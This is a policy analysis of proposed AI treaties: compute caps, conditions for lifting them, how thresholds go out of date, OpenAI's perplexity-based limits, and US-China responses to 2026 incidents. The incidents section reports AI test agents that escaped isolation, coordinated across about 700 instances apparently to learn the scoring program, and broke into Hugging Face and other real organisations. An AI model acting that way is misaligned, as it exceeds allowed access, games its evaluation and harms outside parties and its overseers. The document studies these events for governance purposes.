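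### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before MIRI, in their draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023).

| Subject | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | MIRI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though existing models may keep running |
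| Lighter rules | National regulation from 10²¹ FLOP | American and Chinese approval from 10²² FLOP |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | States gather them into monitored facilities |
| Research | No separate limits | Some research controlled or prohibited |
| Institutions | An agency that members would negotiate later | Council and technical body from the start |
| Revising the limits | Yearly meeting in Geneva, later the agency | Technical body, subject to veto by any council member |
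| Emergencies | Tested plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model, and a hotline between leaders | Temporary changes to thresholds, Protective Actions |

The 2023 treaty would have been far more disruptive because its ban on use would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. MIRI's text also defines its terms more carefully. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with shorter numbers, as many do, could argue that its operations did not count. MIRI's rule counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total.

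The 2023 draft is less specific about who would enforce it. Members would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, which would take over the power to adjust the limits. Miotti has since come to oppose a global regulator.

### How the limits would end

Neither draft includes much about when governments should lift the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a workshop at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Finke (2026) assumes a compute limit like MIRI's and asks what should end it. This is friendly criticism, since Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's report, commented on the paper.

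Finke examined older agreements on arms and the environment, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None of them set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly explain how a state can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He therefore looked for "relaxation conditions", which, if met, would raise the compute limit, either in steps or by enough to end the agreement.

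He judges possible conditions by four tests: how accurately they track the real danger, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. No condition does well on all four:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Developers could also use the last months to prepare for a rush.
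- Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best. But experts do not agree on how much progress is enough, and governments may not accept the verdict of an expert council.
- A period without AI accidents is simple to measure, but anyone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident. A good record under the limits would also say little about what would happen without them.

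MIRI's report discusses conditions of the second kind, including strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving safety problems. These appear in the report's explanation and not in the articles, so they would not bind anyone. Miotti's treaty does contain a condition. The agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely, but the treaty does not specify what evidence would be enough.

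Finke recommends a five-year agreement. Its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If they could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Under Finke's plan the limits would lapse unless members agreed to keep them, whereas under MIRI's they would continue until the United States and China agreed to loosen them. A government in a crisis would probably find it easier to sign an agreement that expires. But if making AI safe takes decades, as MIRI fears, the danger would return when the agreement expired.

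The two also differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. MIRI wants twelve months, so that inspectors have time to make sure the state can no longer train dangerous models. Finke wants four, so that members can leave in time to keep their lead if an outsider starts catching up. He notes that a developer has built a frontier data centre in about four months. He assumes that members could not reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, which MIRI's chip controls are meant to do. If no outsider could develop advanced AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

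### Objections to the draft

The American and Chinese governments would have a great deal of power over everyone else. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a modest model could need written permission from an American and a Chinese official. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. Within countries, governments would gain lists of researchers and the ability to switch off data centres, which could help authoritarian rulers.

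Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave it under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They also suggest keeping governments' new powers narrow and making their use transparent. This reasonably addresses worries about company executives, but it does less for countries outside the council. The website version shows that MIRI could have offered those countries votes.

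The plan for countries that refuse to join raises legal problems as well as the risk of war. Such a country would not have consented to Article XII. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A Security Council resolution would be a firmer legal basis. The United States and China could jointly propose one, although Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

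Scher and colleagues answer that states would act against a threat to their survival regardless of any treaty. With written rules, a government would at least know what would provoke an attack, and the attacker would have to justify it. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. As the drafters acknowledge, those strikes show that governments use force in this way, but not that it works. The council's review of Protective Actions would also be a weak check, since the United States could block a finding against an American strike.

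The agreement would have large drawbacks even if it worked. The authors concede that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead in the technology and hurting industry and financial markets. They argue that running existing models and exempting specialised uses would preserve much of the benefit, and that no other field would accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. A 2023 survey they cite partly supports their concern. In it, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, but most put it lower. Readers who think the chance is far smaller, or that a short pause would be enough, have good reason to reject a halt that could last decades.

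Finally, the draft's measures are too sweeping for most emergencies. A cyberattack on hospitals or a bank failure caused by faulty AI would give governments little reason to gather the world's AI chips into inspected buildings. The draft would also do little about the model responsible, because it leaves existing models running. The drafters say that controlling how people use a dangerous model would need more invasive rules than theirs. The 2023 treaty would be more useful in such cases, because its members would have rehearsed withdrawing a model from use.

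MIRI's main reply is that governments can build up to the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would open secure channels between officials, confidentially disclose their most powerful systems to each other and give notice of major training runs. These steps suit a limited emergency much better than the full agreement. But MIRI's report lists them only as bullet points, without treaty wording, so officials would have to write the text they were most likely to need.

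## How fast technical limits go out of date

A draft agreement held back for a crisis contains the numbers that seemed right when it was written. Scher and colleagues expected MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training runs to become less restrictive before an agreement took effect, because better algorithms and data would make models trained at the cap more capable, "potentially much more". Governments have little experience of capping AI training, but since 2022 the United States and the European Union have written technical limits into other rules.

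### Three limits and what became of them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both limits were provisional, because the Commerce Department was to define its own technical conditions and then update them regularly (Federal Register, 2023).

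The department did not propose a rule until September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10²⁶ figure and mostly changed definitions. Under the order, companies had to report a large computing cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre. The proposal dropped that condition, which would have let a company avoid reporting by spreading its machines over several sites. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, because a developer that counted them as one could have halved its total.

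At that point the threshold was hardly out of date, since it still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms, before the department had finalized its rule.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a figure ten times lower. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Legislators agreed on the number in December 2023, when very few models exceeded it. By mid-2025 more than 30 did, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

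The European Commission can change the computation threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. It left the threshold unchanged when it issued guidelines in July 2025. It could justify raising the threshold to exempt models that are no longer unusual, or lowering it to cover models that have become dangerous with less computation. The exact number matters less in the EU than it did in the United States, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

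American limits on selling AI chips to China went out of date much faster, because a company was trying to get around them. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence for chips that exceeded a set processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at more than 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

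The Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-speed test, added a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size, and required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the limits. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The government restricted it in April 2025 but relented that summer.

| Limit | What changed | How soon | Who could respond |
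|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting threshold, 10²⁶ operations | Definitions, in a proposed rule; then the president revoked the order | 11 months to the proposal, under 15 to revocation | Commerce Department |
| EU systemic-risk threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | The number of models above it, from very few to more than 30 | About 18 months | European Commission, unless Parliament or governments object |
| US chip export limits | Nvidia sold slower-linked chips, then the department dropped the link test | One month, then a year | Commerce Department |

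The Commerce Department took a year to close a gap that Nvidia found in a month, even though the change needed only the US government's approval. Under MIRI's draft, a lasting change to a threshold would need the consent of both the United States and China.

### How a cap loosens on the shelf

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a cap of C permits a model that would have needed C × gᵗ when the drafters set the cap. If g = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ permits after two years what a cap of 9 × 10²⁴ would have permitted at the start.

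Epoch AI and MIRI's technical governance team published estimates in December 2025 that together suggest values of g from about 3 to about 60, with the highest from MIRI's team. The table applies three values in that range to a 10²⁴ cap.

| Yearly gain (g) | What the cap permits after two years, in terms of the original methods | Cap that would be as strict as the original | Time for the cap to become ten times looser |
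|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 15 months |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |

At the lowest rate, the cap is weaker but still has some effect. At the highest, it permits the equivalent of 36 times the American reporting threshold, a threshold that hardly any model exceeded in 2024. Restoring the cap's original strictness would then mean limiting training runs that 16 H100 chips could finish in about five hours, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep a cluster of that size unmonitored.

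Even slow progress matters for models just above the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. If g is 3, a developer could match either model without breaking the cap once the draft agreement has gone unused for about eighteen months.

These figures are very uncertain. The highest annual rate is 20 times the lowest, so their results differ by a factor of 400 after two years. The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Narrow ones count better training algorithms, while broad ones count anything that lets a later, smaller model match an earlier one, including better data and training on a stronger model's answers. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the gains if developers train their models to do well on the tests.

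A treaty should probably use the broad measure, since a developer could use all of these methods to build a dangerous model under the cap. But a high rate of catching up with existing models does not prove that small runs can overtake them. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so the danger comes from small runs that surpass them. Copying from stronger models helps less with surpassing them, so the rate that matters may be well below 60.

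Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If he is right, a cap drafted in 2026 could become obsolete faster than any of the three rates implies.

### Why training compute has become a weaker measure

The calculation assumes that capability comes from training, so limiting training computation limits capability. That assumption was better in 2023. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next piece of text across a huge dataset. They then train it further on particular skills, such as reasoning through a problem in steps. OpenAI's measurements, published in November 2026, show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The AI blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity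 As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later training.

Rules can count the computation in those stages. The Commerce Department's proposal defined training to include fine-tuning, and the EU's AI Act also counts computation that developers use to generate training data. This does not solve the problem if a small amount of extra training brings a large gain, because the total barely increases.

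Developers can also improve results by using more computation each time the model runs, which doesn't add to the training total. A reasoning model may work through thousands of words before it answers, and a company can run many copies on one task.

A compute cap works poorly when a newer model is more capable than an older one but took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was weaker on most tasks. A cap set between the two totals would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

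Training compute has one advantage for a treaty, which is that a developer can estimate it before a run starts and inspectors can check the estimate from the number of chips and the running time, without seeing the model. Any replacement measure would have to work between governments that do not trust each other.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026 (the date given by the Turkish news outlet Anews), OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. In a post on the company's website, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say they want limits that can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To set the thresholds, they favour perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

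Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability p to the token, or short piece of text, that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a test set that the model did not see in training, so a lower score is better. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. The probabilities are calculated on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

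| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40 per cent | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | A later model, groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 per cent | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot yet specify |

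Limiting perplexity solves part of the problem of technical limits going out of date, because perplexity measures the result of pre-training rather than the computation used. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a FLOP cap becomes looser but a perplexity limit does not. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at the AI testing organisation METR and was speaking personally, thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

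Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning. This is the kind of condition for lifting a limit that Finke found missing from older treaties.

He also concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
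- The score does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements outside pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a small improvement would correspond to a larger leap in ability, so equal steps on the scale would not be equal steps in danger.

The third way a limit can go out of date is the most damaging for one kept in reserve. By OpenAI's measurements, a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed roughly three years of progress, including the first reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity would also have gone out of date, but in a different way.

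Figures from different companies are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its own change of method with GPT-4o. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because Pachocki measured the models on the company's internal codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it had little test data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, a trade news report, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different companies are not directly comparable.

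Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a secret test set and having inspectors run it on every model. They would then have to check that the tested model was the one the developer had built. A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models score badly. A company could leave a subject out of pre-training, pass the test, and then teach the model that subject.

For an international agreement, the larger gaps are political. Altman and Brockman do not explain who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, and neither they nor Pachocki proposes a number. A draft treaty could adopt perplexity as its unit, but its drafters would have to choose the limit themselves, with very little evidence from companies other than OpenAI.

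### Ways to keep a limit current

A technical annex can go unchanged for years even when it is easy to amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must routinely declare and what inspectors check. If the convention's executive council recommends a change to the annex, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. The convention entered into force in 1997, but its members did not change the lists until 2019.

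The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals because of an attack. In March 2018 someone used one of these agents to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Soviet scientists had developed the agents decades earlier, and one of the scientists had published formulas in 2008, but no government had persuaded the members to list them. Some officials may have feared that listing the agents would publicise their chemistry. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia, which denied involvement in the attack, proposed its own. The members accepted additions from both proposals in November 2019, and these took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

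The Chemical Weapons Convention's outdated lists did less harm than they might have, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose. The nerve agent used in Salisbury was therefore illegal before it was listed, although it was not subject to routine checks. An AI agreement could work the same way, with a general ban on dangerous systems and a numerical threshold used only to choose which projects inspectors examine first. The EU's AI Act already comes close to this arrangement. The nuclear accident treaties set no numerical limits, but an AI agreement without any would leave inspectors nothing to measure.

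A standing body can update a treaty's technical limits more quickly than states can amend the treaty, if it has the authority and its members agree. But a treaty drafted in advance has no such body until states adopt it. Governments could partly solve this by asking their AI safety institutes to publish an agreed compute figure each year, and the treaty would use the latest figure when it took effect. That would require cooperation before the crisis, though much less than a treaty would.

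Rules based on what models can do do not go out of date as compute figures do, and the United States moved towards such rules in 2026. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June relies on a secret test of cyber abilities. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

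The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note from the American law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it would also make a limit hard to use in an international agreement, since the United States could hardly ask China to accept a limit that China could not see.

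Capability tests also go out of date. Pachocki points out that models had mostly mastered the benchmarks from the GPT-3 era by the time GPT-4 arrived. The tests also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being built, so an agreement with that aim would probably still need a compute cap.

The simplest way to keep an unused draft current is to revise it regularly, which suits private drafters. MIRI could publish a new cap every six months without anyone's approval, whereas revising an official draft may require a mandate from the states that negotiated it. If the yearly gain is a factor of 3 or 6, yearly revisions would keep the cap within a factor of six of its original strictness. If it is a factor of 60, the cap would become almost eight times looser between editions even with revisions every six months.

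Redrafting cannot continue indefinitely, because each revision lowers the cap towards a level that inspectors cannot enforce. An unmonitored 16-chip cluster could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to that level after about four years if training efficiency tripled each year, two and a half years if it rose 6-fold each year, and thirteen months if it rose 60-fold. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to stop this decline, but they would begin only when governments adopted the agreement.

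## The AI incidents of 2026 and the agreements that followed

In the emergency of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step) broke into the systems of outside organisations. A compute cap would have done little about this. Governments responded with a few short texts over the next four months. The most concrete was a promise by the United States and China to set up a channel for warning each other of such incidents, but by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly how it would work.

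### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

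Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

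The companies reported harm only to computer systems, and nothing comparable to the radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 1986. The companies themselves took the strictest measures that followed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after further incidents.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI during trade talks in the United States on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped they could reach a common view of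 the main risks, including agents that escape control and non-state hackers.

President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House announced the agreement on 25 September, five days after the Treasury talks and nearly ten weeks after OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by analysts at an American security nonprofit, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced plans for the line before the leaders met.

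The United States and China published separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The American statement used President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", and put the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese statement used "AI" and put it "in" November. The Straits Times reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, although Beijing's statement did not use it.

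Differences like these do no harm in a press statement, but negotiators must settle them before adopting a treaty. The passages on AI don't set out how governments would consent to be bound or what would happen if one ignored an incident. They are political promises that each government can interpret as it likes.

They are also too short to tell whether they borrowed from any earlier draft. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft already included the idea of a hotline. The closest thing to a usable model was the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which lists what a warning must contain and requires states to name a contact point.

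EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November neither government had announced who would run the channel or what would happen after a warning. Bessent said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash.

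An agreed definition would matter most when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that it had not ordered the intrusion. In July, Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. Washington can't warn Beijing until the company responsible has found out and reported the intrusion, so the channel will also depend on what each country requires its developers to report.

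### What was left for November

Chinese officials said they had run out of time. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, people involved in the negotiations explained that September's schedule had been very tight, so the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. The account, whose name is Yuyuan Tantian in English, listed three tasks:

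- Grading risks. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control.
- Reporting incidents. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report.
- Wider participation. They would let more countries have a say, because people everywhere would bear the consequences.

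The first two are close to what the IAEA's experts had worked out for nuclear accidents before Chernobyl. The last matters to countries such as Australia, which would get no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing even when its own systems had been attacked.

Arrangements for the session remained vague through the autumn. *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, reports that on 8 October a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman when the session would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the reporter to another department. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

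Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The separate US–China AI dialogue session had not yet taken place five days later, when Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which described it as still due in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dates the session to 27 November and says officials were preparing it within the framework of the trade talks.

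It is unclear whether the session took place. No results are publicly known on staffing, follow-up, or how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have another chance to announce something.

### An understanding without a text

Bessent is the only source for the one new commitment reported from the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person taking part. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

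VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, points out that the ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. The US government has not explained which.

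This is the only outcome with an obvious precedent. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but the 2024 pledge at least appeared in official accounts of that meeting. The incidents of 2026 probably had little influence on this outcome, since none involved weapons.

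### The White House accord and the joint statement

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

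It is also a promise between a government and companies, so it places no duty on other states. Its closest predecessor is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei wanted independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

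Seventeen days later, the accord included outside auditors but apparently nothing on pace. The overlap suggests officials used ideas the companies already had, but it does not show that anyone copied Amodei's wording. An auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day.

About twenty countries and the European Union have issued a joint statement on human control of AI. Such statements usually leave each government to decide what to do. Xi used almost the same phrase in Shenzhen, and Bessent used a version of it for military operations. Governments with very different policies can endorse human control as long as nobody specifies which decisions it covers.

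| Outcome | Who produced it | Time taken | What it commits anyone to | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue | American and Chinese officials, with a separate statement by each government | Five days from the Treasury talks to the announcement | A channel and more talks, with no published rules | The idea of a hotline, but no evident wording |
| Shenzhen understanding | Trump and Xi | One meeting | Human involvement in major military action, on Bessent's account | The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons |
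| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Signed 17 days after Amodei's essay | Voluntary controls and outside audits | Resembles part of Amodei's proposal |

### Calls for more, and the refusals

Some AI developers wanted governments to go further. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and OpenAI later proposed limits based on perplexity. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could stay in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

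Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She said this "can't wait until 2027". Miotti had urged governments to take the same opportunity.

The American government's position hardly changed. In September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. After agreeing to the incident channel a year later, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

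He was less firmly opposed to arrangements with China alone. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, also writes that he announced "joint guardrails". Nobody has published any such guardrails, so the remark shows at most that he would consider a bilateral text, though he would refuse a global one.

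China has called for coordination on safety but has rejected slowing development. A slowdown would be a bad deal for the country that is behind, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China could see a limit on training as another part of the same policy.

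No official draft existed, so both objections concern the idea of limits rather than a particular clause.

### Too small a shock, or no text to use

One explanation for such limited results is that the incidents were not serious enough. The July attack, in which an American company's AI agents broke into another company, fell far short of the shared, undeniable harm that Wilkinson and colleagues associate with lasting rules. Bessent blamed it on OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. By November he was describing Chinese models as the source of AI-based attacks and American laboratories' lead as the best defence against them, which would make the incidents a reason to compete harder.

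Analysts who follow the two countries expect little more without a larger shock. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, predicted that fatal mistakes with military AI would recur until a catastrophic one made everyone reconsider. The incidents only partly fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because the first of Anthropic's breaches happened more than three months before the public heard of any of them.

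The other explanation is that governments were briefly willing to act but had nothing official to adopt. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the "policy window" was open and both sides were willing, though it speaks for one of the two governments and so had reason to sound hopeful. Still, two rivals who had no official AI dialogue under way in the summer agreed to one, and to an incident channel, within days of discussing them. They left out the definition of an incident, the deadline, the list of what to report and the contact on each side that a reserve text normally supplies.

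The nuclear case makes this explanation more plausible. The drafters in 1986 could copy the list of what a warning should contain from the IAEA's guidelines, but nobody had agreed on an equivalent for AI. The existing private drafts dealt mainly with other subjects. MIRI's draft had been public for eight months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it had articles on chips, training runs and research but none on warning another government that an agent had escaped.

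But a lack of time explains what happened in September better than what happened in November. American and Chinese officials had two months between the announcement and the planned session, while the experts who drafted the nuclear conventions took 26 days. In September Beijing also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing accidents. Unlike the AI officials, the military officials already had working groups, which met in Washington and Shanghai in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the memorandum was unfinished that month and that progress was slow because officials within the US administration disagreed. Disagreement of this kind, which a finished draft would not have settled, may also have slowed the AI officials.

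The first explanation is much stronger for limits on training, because neither government wanted them and even a perfect draft would have gone unused. The second applies to incident warnings, because both governments had already said yes to them and could well have adopted an official text of two or three pages in September. Before July, no government had assigned anyone the work such a text needed, including deciding which country, the one where the agents were built or the one they attacked, judges whether an incident is serious enough to report.
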